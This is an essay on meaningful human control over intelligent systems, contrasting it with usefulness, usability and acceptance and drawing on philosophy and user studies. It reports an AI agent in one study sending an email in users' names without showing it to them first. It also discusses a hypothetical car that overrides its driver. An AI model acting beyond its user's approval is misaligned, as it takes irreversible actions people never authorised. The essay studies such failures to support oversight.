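# Meaningful human control as a design requirement for intelligent systems, alongside usefulness, usability and acceptance

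## Where the demand for human control comes from

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people stay in control of an intelligent system, and answerable for what it does, even when nobody steers it moment by moment. The phrase dates from 2013, when campaigners against autonomous weapons began to use it. Philosophers and engineers have since applied it to self-driving cars, medical software and other civilian technology. They use it there alongside three older tests of a good design: usefulness (the system does something its users need done), usability (users can work it effectively and without undue effort) and acceptance (users and others it affects are willing to have it used).

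*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) illustrates the worry behind the requirement with an invented case. A family owns a robot dog that can adjust its own way of walking. Through trial and error, it learns to gallop, which reduces friction with the floor and makes the battery last longer. While galloping, it runs into a small child and injures him. The manufacturer never programmed a gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias modelled the dog on Sony's AIBO, a real product that could already learn new words and movements.

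### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine causes harm, it is usually clear who is to blame. The operator is responsible if the machine worked as its manufacturer specified; otherwise the manufacturer is. Responsibility passes to the operator with the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do and so gives the operator control over it. For example, someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is at fault, but if the candle explodes, its maker is. Some losses are accidents for which nobody is to blame, and society absorbs the loss, as when a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking twenty minutes to arrive.

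Matthias argues that learning machines upset this arrangement because responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose what to do in light of them. The maker of a machine that keeps learning after its sale lacks that knowledge, since the machine's surroundings now shape part of its behaviour. A conventional programmer can read and correct every line of a program, but a neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights, which its designer can probe only by feeding in test cases. Reinforcement learning reduces the designer's control further. A system that learns by trial and error while in use will make mistakes, and its designer has to permit them for it to work at all.

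Requiring a human expert to check each decision can defeat the purpose of a machine. Matthias gives the example of a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images, built for rural areas without a senior pathologist. Good average performance does not solve the problem either, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best does not establish who should answer for the lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. Society must therefore either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, in which harm occurs and nobody can properly bear responsibility for it.

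Some philosophers doubt that this is a problem. Simpson and Müller argued in 2016 that bridges and buildings also sometimes collapse with nobody at fault, and that society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. They think the same holds for AI if its makers keep failures as rare as the technology allows and minimise the risk to each person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, grant that some gaps are tolerable but find the argument close to circular. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but its meaning is still in dispute for a system whose behaviour depends on a chain of manufacturers, programmers and users. That reply seems right, though it does not refute the point that having someone to blame is not worth every sacrifice.

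### Four kinds of gap

Matthias wrote mainly about blame, which is only one of the things people mean by responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci separate four.

Their culpability gap is the one Matthias described. Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it presupposes intention, knowledge or control. Suppose an automated car crashes. One company built the car, another supplied its digital systems, a third supplied the machine learning, and data from other drivers changed how the car behaves. A standards agency and a traffic authority were also involved. The crash was avoidable, but each party can truthfully say that it could not have foreseen or prevented it. Such excuses weaken everyone's incentive to take care. They also make victims less likely to receive compensation, and may lead people to look for scapegoats.

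Moral accountability is a milder demand, the duty to explain one's reasons to other people whether or not anyone is looking for someone to blame. A doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic program may be unable to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and this gap in accountability can arise even when nothing has gone wrong.

Officials owe more formal explanations, to a public forum that can question and judge them, and the gap here is in public accountability. When an agency automates its decisions, discretion passes from the case worker who meets the citizen to programmers and data analysts, often in private firms. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take their example from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not explain the failures of welfare systems they ran for some US states.

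Active responsibility is forward-looking and concerns the harm people ought to prevent and the good they ought to do. People may fail to meet it because they do not recognize a duty or because they cannot carry it out. A technology manager, for example, may believe that her job is to make life more comfortable for the public and that her products' effects on privacy are not her concern. Soldiers may know that they must use a new weapon lawfully but fail to do so because they had too little training or could not resist pressure from their superiors.

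If this analysis is correct, the unpredictability of learning machines is one cause among several. Long before machine learning, bureaucracies produced a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that none of them is responsible for it. It also follows that no single remedy will be enough, since a fully explainable algorithm would not give the manager a sense of duty and a new liability law would not help the doctor explain a diagnosis. The concept of a responsibility gap may itself need more work. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes two narrower ones to replace it, "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments".

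### From weapons talks to civilian technology

The phrase "meaningful human control" began as a criticism of a British government promise. In March 2013 a defence minister assured parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and held that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from Article 36, a British group that campaigns for legal limits on weapons, compared the two statements.

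Article 36 argued that almost any weapon would meet a requirement for "human control" alone, because a person sets some of the parameters of every mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon. The group therefore asked for meaningful human control over each individual attack. Under its proposal, the operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a target, and the likely effects of striking it. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who weigh the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the consequences.

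Later that year the group raised the question with diplomats in Article 36's *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2013). The convention is a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. Its members held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, which 87 countries attended, according to Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*. Many states welcomed "meaningful human control" as a basis for discussion and others wanted more work on the phrase, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. In 2018 the treaty's expert group agreed that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use lethal force. *Filling the Empty Box*, from the European Society of International Law (ESIL), finds that the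 consensus goes no further. There are still no binding rules. In November 2026 the treaty's members gave their experts two more years to draft a text and left open whether it will be binding, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

The phrase "meaningful human control" has spread partly because it is vague. UNIDIR noted that people without technical knowledge can use it, and that the laws of war already contain undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". But speakers soon dropped Article 36's reference to individual attacks, and it became unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, some of its functions or each use of it. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* concludes that the phrase has yet to yield a clear and enforceable standard. Engineers who have to build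 a compliant system need a more precise definition than diplomats need to continue their discussions.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands did much of the work of making the idea precise. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published a general account of meaningful human control in 2018, and a team of engineers, philosophers and psychologists applied it to automated driving in a project from 2017 to 2021. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022) sum up the results in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*. They observe that accounts written for weapons mostly set standards for one designated operator, such as a military commander. The international road traffic conventions of 1949 and 1968 similarly treat control as one person's power to steer a vehicle directly. An automated car may have no such person in it, so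 the Delft team asks instead that people and institutions remain ultimately in control, though not necessarily directly.

### In, on and out of the loop

Researchers and policymakers often describe a person's role in an automated system in relation to a loop, the cycle in which the system senses its surroundings, decides and acts. A person *in* the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A person *on* the loop watches the system act and can step in to correct or stop it. When people are *out of* the loop, no one can intervene while the system runs.

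These positions describe only where the person stands in relation to the system, not how much control they have. Someone in the loop may do no more than approve whatever appears on a screen. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must amount to more than pressing a button on a computer's instructions. Santoni de Sio and colleagues see the same danger in civilian systems, where people can lose track of their role and become unable to steer the system, yet remain technically in the loop or even legally liable.

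A person on the loop can intervene, but that power is of little use without the time and knowledge to exercise it. Matthias mentions software that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey building and handles too many variables, too quickly, for anyone to supervise it as it works. In other cases the machine has information that its supervisor lacks.

A person can be out of the loop and still have control. Some weapons use sensors to select a target only after launch. As Article 36 described it in 2013, the case for their lawfulness depends on the operator understanding beforehand what the sensor responds to and limiting where or for how long it operates. UNIDIR cites a 1907 Hague convention that limits how long unanchored sea mines stay active as a precedent, but doubts that time limits are enough, since a user could reactivate the system whenever its time ran out.

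To judge whether control is meaningful, then, one has to look beyond the person at the console. In an essay for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, one of the concept's originators stresses that this control consists of processes and rules, and that confusing it with physical control over a weapon muddles the legal debate. The Delft team likewise defines an automated driving system to include drivers, policy makers and traffic regulations as well as the technology. A *human-AI system* is the people, the software or machine, and the rules and organisation around them, treated as one unit. For the robot dog, this means asking what limits the maker placed on its learning and what information the manual gave the parents about it, as well as whether anyone could have grabbed it in time.

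### Control as an engineering requirement

Riekki and Mämmelä (2021) bring the idea into general engineering in *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World*, which proposes what the field of information and communications technology should study and teach. They expect intelligent systems to run vehicles, factories and household appliances, and to do less visible work, such as deciding what content online services show. They write that people can accept intelligent systems that are useful, easy to use and ethical, meaning that the systems behave according to a society's values, norms and laws. In addition to acceptance, they require that humans have power over the intelligent systems they make.

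The paper gives largely practical reasons for human control. Parts without a backup can fail, sensors can contradict one another, and an automated vehicle can lose its network connection. A system may also do exactly what its designers intended when the design itself is flawed. Acceptance and control therefore both place requirements on the product, including security against intruders, a way for people to decide which operations to allow, and interfaces for monitoring the system and taking over. The paper is a research agenda and does not test whether such features would leave people in control.

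Riekki and Mämmelä take their definition of control from the 2018 Delft account, which sets two conditions. *Tracking* requires that the system's behaviour change when the relevant human reasons change. *Tracing* requires that its behaviour lead back to at least one person with a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

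## How control differs from usefulness, usability and acceptance

Designers knew how to specify and test usefulness, usability and acceptance well before anyone asked for meaningful human control. Usefulness concerns what users need, usability what they manage to do, and acceptance what they are willing to have around them. Meaningful human control concerns how the human-AI system behaves and who can answer for its behavior, and a satisfied user may be unable to judge either.

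### Usefulness and usability

Researchers who study how people use computers usually call usefulness "utility". Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Tool use*, describe it as a match between what a system can do and the tasks people have. Users are the natural judges of this match because the tasks are theirs, but some discover what they want from a tool only by using it, and even experienced users cannot always explain what they gain from it. Developers therefore have to ask users both before building the system and after people have worked with it for a while.

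Most researchers take their definition of usability from the international standard ISO 9241-11, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), which defines it as the extent to which specified users can use a system to reach specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency relates the result to the time, effort, money and materials used. Satisfaction is how far users' physical, mental and emotional responses meet their needs and expectations.

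A product's usability depends on who uses it and under what conditions. A map display that a trained dispatcher reads at a glance may confuse a volunteer in a moving vehicle. To judge usability, evaluators watch people from the intended group attempt realistic tasks, record errors and completion times, and ask how satisfied they were. They can do this as soon as a prototype exists, and they can set targets beforehand, such as a new user installing the program within an hour. Users' preferences are an imperfect guide to how well a system works for them. Hornbæk and colleagues cite a comparison of 57 studies in which preference and performance usually agreed, but in many cases users preferred the system with which they performed measurably worse.

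ISO uses the term "use error" instead of "user error" to avoid implying that the user is responsible for the mistake. This is sensible when the aim is to improve a design, but it means a system can pass a usability test even though nobody has decided who should be responsible for what it does.

### Acceptance

In the 1990s the usability engineer Jakob Nielsen divided a system's acceptability into a practical and a social part. Practical acceptability covers cost, reliability, compatibility with other systems, and usefulness. Nielsen used "usefulness" to cover both utility and usability, but in this report it means utility alone. Social acceptability depends on whether using the system fits the norms and roles of the place where people use it. An app that secretly records meetings may be cheap and reliable but still socially unacceptable in most offices.

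Nielsen's scheme lists what matters but not how much each item counts. Davis (1989) tried to measure this in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, and the result became known as the technology acceptance model. Its two predictors are perceived usefulness, a person's belief that a system will improve their work, and perceived ease of use, their belief that it will take little effort. Davis developed a six-question scale for each and tested the scales in two studies with 152 users and four programs. Usefulness had a correlation of 0.63 with how much people said they already used a program and 0.85 with how much they expected to use one in future, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For ease of use, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.59. Davis's analysis suggested that ease of use may matter mainly because it makes a program seem more useful.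 Users reported both current and expected use themselves, which may have inflated the correlations.

Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989), in *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, found that after 14 weeks, perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variation in people's intentions to use a system, while social norms had no effect. Later researchers brought social influence back into their models, the best known of which is the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology (Venkatesh and colleagues, 2003). Its version of perceived usefulness is performance expectancy, which TheoryHub's *performance expectancy* entry defines as the belief that a system will help a person "to attain gains in job performance". The model also includes effort expectancy, practical support for using the system, and social influence, which is how far people think that those who matter to them want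 them to use it.

Acceptance models predict fairly well whether people will take up a system, but none of their predictors measures whether anyone controls it. For instance, a manager's encouragement can increase the use of a scheduling program without changing how the program assigns shifts or who can correct it.

### Why acceptance does not establish control

Riekki and Mämmelä add trust to the usual predictors of acceptance because intelligent systems will make so many decisions. They want designers to earn that trust by showing people the grounds for those decisions and how the system uses their data. But they still treat acceptance as a result of a system being useful, easy to use and ethical, whereas control is a condition that a system can meet or fail to meet regardless of how users feel.

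Control is not entirely separate from acceptance. Riekki and Mämmelä connect human control with respect for human autonomy, one of the principles in the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI. If an ethical system must respect autonomy, then a system outside human control is arguably unethical, and people should not accept it. But surveys and sales figures measure what people do accept, not what they should, and people often accept a system without knowing much about how it works. A specification that relied on acceptance to guarantee control would therefore depend on users noticing when control was missing.

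| Requirement | What it asks | Who judges it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Does the system do something its users need done? | Users, in light of their own tasks | Before development and after a period of use |
| Usability | Can these users reach these goals effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in this setting? | Evaluators who observe and question representative users | From the first prototype, and again when users, tasks or setting change |
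| Acceptance | Are users and others affected willing to have it used? | Those people themselves | Before adoption and as they gain experience |
| Control | Does its behaviour answer to the relevant human reasons, and can people who understand it answer for it? | People who can examine the whole human-AI system, such as developers, auditors and accident investigators | Before release, during use and after an incident |

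Suppose a household lets an AI agent order its groceries. The food arrives on time, the bills fall, and everyone is pleased. Then a daughter develops a nut allergy. Her parents type this into the app, but the orders do not change, because the software that picks the products never receives such messages. Nobody at the company has noticed. The family had lacked this kind of control from the start, but a customer survey the week before would have found nothing wrong, because they accepted the system and had not yet needed that control.

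A hospital could have the opposite problem with software that proposes drug doses. A pharmacist who understands the software's limits checks each dose, can change or reject it, and signs for the result. But each check takes her through twelve screens, and patients wait hours for their medicine. She has control, but the system is close to unusable. Her control is also unlikely to last, because the pressure of the queue will teach her to click through the screens without reading them.

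A system can be usable and under human control without being useful. A program that sorts email into folders may work perfectly, explain every choice and follow every correction, yet be useless to someone who receives three emails a day.

Users of smart glasses with cameras and the people around them can disagree about whether the glasses are acceptable. The wearer may find them handy and easy to operate, while the people in front of the camera have not agreed to be filmed. Hornbæk and colleagues report that researchers gauge social acceptability with words such as "creepy" and "impolite", and that onlookers' reactions count as well as users', so the result depends on who is asked. Other researchers asked experts what would make such glasses more acceptable, and the experts put usefulness and usability ahead of privacy, though passers-by might have ranked them differently. ISO's definition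 of a stakeholder includes people whom a system affects only indirectly, and ISO counts harm to them as harm from use. However, satisfaction, the part of usability closest to acceptance, covers only the user.

### How a little control wins acceptance

People often abandon a statistical forecast once they have seen it make mistakes, even when their own forecasts are worse. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its answers. In the three main experiments, participants used nine facts about each of a set of final-year high-school students to estimate the students' percentile ranks on a standardised mathematics test. They earned more money for more accurate estimates. They could get help from a statistical model, which the researchers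 truthfully told them was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 288 participants each judged 20 students. Among those who had to choose between their own estimates and the model's unchanged estimates, 32 per cent chose the model. The share was 76 per cent among participants who could adjust each of the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles, and 73 per cent among those who could overrule 10 of the 20 estimates entirely.

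The second experiment, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment. When no adjustment was allowed, 47 per cent chose the model. The shares were 71, 71 and 68 per cent with limits of 10, 5 and 2 percentiles respectively, and the differences between those three were small enough to be chance. Participants did not use the full adjustment allowed, and those who could move an estimate by 2 percentiles moved it by 1.33 on average.

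In the third experiment, 818 people made ten estimates by a method the researchers assigned, learned how well they had done, and then chose a method for ten more. People who could adjust the model's estimates by up to 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as those who could change them freely, and both groups were more satisfied than people who could not change them. Being allowed to make changes also made people more willing to give up that option, with 30 per cent choosing the unaltered model for the second round, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not been able to change it. Limiting the adjustments also improved accuracy. In the second round, people who made limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.25 for those who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who relied on their own judgement.

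This is encouraging for an organisation that wants its staff to use a good model, but troubling as evidence about control. A participant with good reason to think an estimate was 30 percentiles too high could lower it by only 2, which would leave most of the error in place. Yet allowing this small adjustment raised the share of people willing to use the model by 21 percentage points. A company could also win acceptance by giving users token control, and nobody could tell from its adoption figures how little control they had. Nor could anyone tell from a test of usefulness, since accuracy might even improve.

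The experiments have limits that affect this reading. Participants knew exactly how much they could change, so they were not deceived. The model also used the same nine facts as they did, so keeping their forecasts close to the model's did little harm. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve a forecast when people have important information that the model lacks, which is often the reason for wanting a person in control. They did not test professional forecasters or limits below 2 percentiles. The effect also occurred with human forecasts in a further study, where the power to make small changes raised people's willingness to use another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, about as much as it did for an algorithm's.

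Controls that do nothing seem to have little effect on satisfaction. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in *The Illusion of Control*, found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with settings, whether or not the settings worked. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested this again with 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed with no setting, a working slider for the popularity of posts, or a fake one. The fake slider raised satisfaction only slightly, and only among people who moved it. Similarly, in the 17 experiments in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, with 10,825 participants, choosing between equivalent options rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted. Perceived control, the control people feel they have, is thus harder to fake than the 2018 study suggested.

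Outside a laboratory, though, users often cannot check. Hsu and colleagues recall that Facebook once let people restrict their data to "Friends Only" while still sharing it with outside apps their friends used. That case ended in a lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement.

### Studies of current AI assistants

The difference between acceptance and control matters more with AI agents, because they act as well as advise. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) reviews earlier research, which found that people strongly prefer to keep the lead and have AI assist them, and that trust is the factor most closely associated with what they delegate.

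In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life. Respondents wanted to delegate more when they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less when they feared life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. People were most willing to delegate communication and travel, and more reluctant about health and professional work.

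Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people want "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work while a person stays involved or has the final say. Their figures only partly support the idea that people want the final say. They asked everyone open to some automation how the AI should do the task, and sorted each answer into one or more categories. In about 66 per cent of answers, people asked for help or collaboration, and in 48 per cent they asked the AI to do the task itself. They explicitly reserved review, approval, choice or a final decision for a person in just 8.8 per cent. The question did not mention approval, so more people would probably want it than the figure suggests. Still, a developer who gathered requirements by asking users what they wanted might hear very little about control.

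People object much more when they see an agent act without asking them. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students asked it to find a payment deadline, write to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check an assignment before submission. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask first. For four of the tasks, trust was between 3.80 and 3.95 and the wish to be asked was between 2.40 and 2.85. For the email, trust fell to 3.10 and the wish to be asked rose to 4.65. The agent had sent the email without showing it to the students, and all 20 objected.

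Some of the students had told the agent to send the email. One acknowledged this but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review the text. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user thinks the work was good enough but regrets that the agent went ahead without permission. The quality of the email may explain part of the reaction, because the students also rated it the least successful of the five tasks, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 or more for the others. The email was the only task that involved a message to another person, so the study cannot separate the effect of taking an action that can't be undone from the effect of contacting someone. The study also used a test account and invented documents, so nothing real was at stake.

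Even so, the students did not reject the agent. They found it easy to learn (4.60), thought it could save them time (4.30) and expected to use it in future if it had the right safeguards (4.45). None ruled out using it. A developer who measured only usefulness, usability and willingness to use would have seen good results and missed that the agent sent messages in users' names without their approval. The two studies also differ on email. Wheeler and colleagues' respondents were especially willing to delegate communication, while the students wanted to approve the one message their agent sent. The most likely explanation is that people are happy to delegate the writing but want to decide whether to send the message.

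### Where the requirements support each other and where they conflict

Showing the email before sending it would have served every requirement. A clear preview improves usability by helping users catch errors, and it improves control by giving them a real chance to stop the action. It would probably have helped acceptance too, since 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews. More generally, control depends on a minimum of usability, because an operator who cannot find the stop button cannot stop the machine in practice.

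Confirmation steps take time, however. Pochampally and colleagues note that previews slow an agent down, and that an agent may be unable to preview every step of a long task when later steps depend on earlier results. Users may respond to too many permission settings by allowing or blocking everything, and they may ignore an activity log that records every file the agent opens. In their ratings, the students wanted the agent to ask before it wrote to a professor but cared much less about being asked before it searched a folder. This suggests that designers can reduce interruptions by reserving them for actions that reach other people or that nobody can undo.

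Features that make people think are often unpopular. Some decision aids, for instance, make users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Wheeler and colleagues cite research in which such features made people less likely to follow bad advice but made the system less convenient and less satisfying to use. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026), in *Am I in Control?*, found a similar tension when they altered the TikTok feed to strengthen users' sense of agency, the feeling of directing their own actions. Participants most liked having the feed divided into pages, but this change had subtler measured effects than other changes.

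Smooth automation creates a less obvious conflict. A system that demands less of people is more efficient to use, but it also gives them less reason to keep watching it. In a study cited by Wheeler and colleagues, knowledge workers who had more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. Those are self-reports, and checking less may be reasonable where the AI is reliable. But a person who has stopped checking is less likely to notice when it is wrong. A short usability test is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the participant is alert and the system is new, and the problem may take weeks of faultless operation to develop.

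## The two conditions: tracking human reasons and tracing responsibility

A supervisor who has stopped checking an automated system can usually still switch it off. She has some control over it, but perhaps not the kind that would make it fair to hold her responsible for its mistakes. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to work out what that kind of control requires, starting from the much older question of how much control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them.

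### Guidance control

Everything people do has causes, including their genes, their upbringing and the state of their brains. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is ever morally responsible. Libertarians believe that humans have a special power to act free of such causes. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, as long as they had rational control over those actions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven prefer compatibilism partly because, if responsibility depended on a power that only humans have, people might no longer be responsible for decisions they handed to a machine.

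The two conditions are modelled on the theory of *guidance control* in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person has guidance control over an action if the process that led them to act, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if it enables a person to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and to act on them, in a fairly wide range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and know that helping would be safe, yet be unable to leave the house. She is not to blame, because she recognises the reason but cannot act on it. A neighbour who stays indoors out of laziness is to blame, because he could have acted on the same reason. The theory therefore requires the ability to respond to good reasons, even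 if the person does not use it.

The requirement that the mechanism be the person's own excludes brainwashing and subliminal persuasion, which can leave someone responding to another person's reasons. People make a mechanism their own by taking responsibility for it, which involves seeing that their decisions affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for the effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on chance.

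Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control covers processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that people also decide and act through machines, so the mechanism behind an outcome can include software, equipment and other people. They apply both halves of guidance control to the whole human-AI system. Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and ownership becomes the tracing condition. A system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

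### The tracking condition

The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan leaves the room when Federer is about to beat Nadal in the Wimbledon final. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the time with last year's final, which Federer also won against Nadal. The fan returns, sees Federer serving for the match, switches off the television and concludes that he is the champion. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but she does not know that he won.

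Nozick explains why with four requirements. A person knows a proposition P if:

- P is true;
- the person believes P;
- if P were false, the person would not believe it;
- if P were true, the person would believe it.

The fan fails the third requirement, because she would have believed in Federer's victory even if he had gone on to lose. A working thermometer passes the equivalent test, because it reads 20 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and would read lower if the room were colder. A thermometer stuck at 20 would also be right in that room, but it does not track the temperature.

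Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same test to what a system does. A system passes if it would have behaved differently to match the relevant human reasons had those reasons been different. It must "be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", and someone must be able to demonstrate and verify that it is. This requires the system to register the relevant facts as well as people's reasons. The household's AI agent failed the test because it kept ordering the same groceries after the daughter's nut allergy changed her parents' reasons. It would also have failed if it had received the parents' message but could not identify which products contained nuts.

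Good results do not prove that a system tracks reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was responding to the snow behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

The same reasoning applies to systems that do the right thing by luck. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, mentions a hiring program that recommends rejecting an applicant because of her skin colour. She later turns out to have forged her diploma, which was a good reason to reject her. Kozlovski sets the case aside as a coincidence, but the counterfactual test shows that the program did not track the good reason, because it would have recommended rejecting her even if her diploma had been genuine.

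However, no tester can try every alternative. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that are only probably right, and say that people may have to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. Tests can therefore show that a system fails to track a reason, but they can only provide evidence that it succeeds. The quality of that evidence depends on which cases testers choose. If every wolf in the test photographs had also stood in snow, the classifier would have scored full marks. Testers need cases that separate the reason they care about from whatever usually accompanies it.

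Designers can also meet the tracking condition by changing a system's surroundings. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still track the relevant reasons on a road that cyclists cannot enter.

### Proximal and distal reasons

A driver may steer right for several reasons at once: to leave the motorway, to get home, to be in bed early and to do well at work the next day. Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio proposed in 2020 that designers arrange such reasons on a scale according to how closely they bear on the system's behaviour. *Proximal reasons* are simple and close to a single action, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal reasons* are broader and further from the action. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, count plans, values, the commitments that come with a role and institutional norms as distal reasons.

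The scale of reasons builds partly on a 1985 model by the traffic psychologist John Michon, who divided driving into planning a trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the controls. Michon's model concerns what a driver does, and by its standards a passenger who only names a destination might have some control over an automated car, as might the car's software. The scale also includes people outside the car. Drivers typically supply the proximal reasons, while governments and societies supply distal ones through laws and customs.

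Consider a car that can steer and brake by itself on a motorway but needs its driver to stay alert. The car turns when she turns the wheel, slows down when she brakes, and takes over when she switches on the automated mode, so it responds to all her proximal reasons (her immediate intentions). After an hour her attention drifts, and a lorry crosses the road ahead. The car's sensors do not recognise the lorry, and she does not brake. The car has failed to respond to her plan to arrive safely.

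Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had in mind a fatal crash of this kind in 2016. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so a test of its pedals and steering would have found nothing wrong. The car would have tracked the plan to arrive safely only if it had recognised the lorry, or had noticed earlier that its driver was no longer ready to act and then pulled over. Either change would mean more automation. The theory therefore implies that a more automated car can be under greater human control, which is surprising if control means having one's hands on the wheel.

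When reasons conflict, a system needs a way to choose between them. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate this with a simple rule that the system should follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their example, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog, and the car lets her. When she fails to notice a wreck in her lane, the car steers around it, because her intention to keep going straight conflicts with her plan to get home safely.

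Kozlovski objects that the rule requires a "proximity value" for every reason, although there may be no common unit for measuring such different things. This seems too harsh, since the rule only needs reasons to be put in order, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that the value is only relative. A more serious problem is that a reason's distance from an action is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose a passenger had planned to be at work by nine but suddenly feels ill and wants the car to stop. Under the rule, the plan would take priority and the car would keep driving. The rule's inventors acknowledge that other rules are possible, and the scale is probably more useful as a checklist of reasons that designers might overlook than as a way to rank them.

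### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition refers to the "relevant" reasons of the "relevant" people without saying who they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that they be human. A system that does not always follow its operator can still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently follows the relevant reasons of others, such as its designers or lawmakers. For automated cars, they suggest that the traffic rules should always count and some unwritten customs of the road should sometimes count, but a driver's eccentric interpretation of the rules possibly should not.

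Mecacci and Santoni de Sio illustrate the conflict with a second driver, John, who comes upon the same wreck as Lucy. He knows he ought to stop and help but is tired and wants to go home. When he presses the accelerator, the car disables his controls, pulls over, calls the emergency services and tells him to get out and assist. This puts the legal duty to rescue and the victims' interests above John's plans. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio use the example to show that a car can respond to society's reasons as well as its owner's, and that reasonable people may disagree about which should prevail. They do not recommend that manufacturers build such a car.

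The law will settle some of these disputes, but many conflicts involve only lawful wishes. A passenger may want the fastest route, the owner may want the most fuel-efficient one, and the residents of a quiet street may want the car to stay on the main road. The manufacturer will decide when it writes the routing software if nobody else does. Santoni de Sio and colleagues regard the choice of relevant people and reasons as largely a matter for society, and think that no standard could or should fix it permanently. That is reasonable as philosophy, but it allows two engineers to accept the theory, test the same car and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is under meaningful human control. They would at least know that they disagreed about whose reasons mattered rather than about how the car worked.

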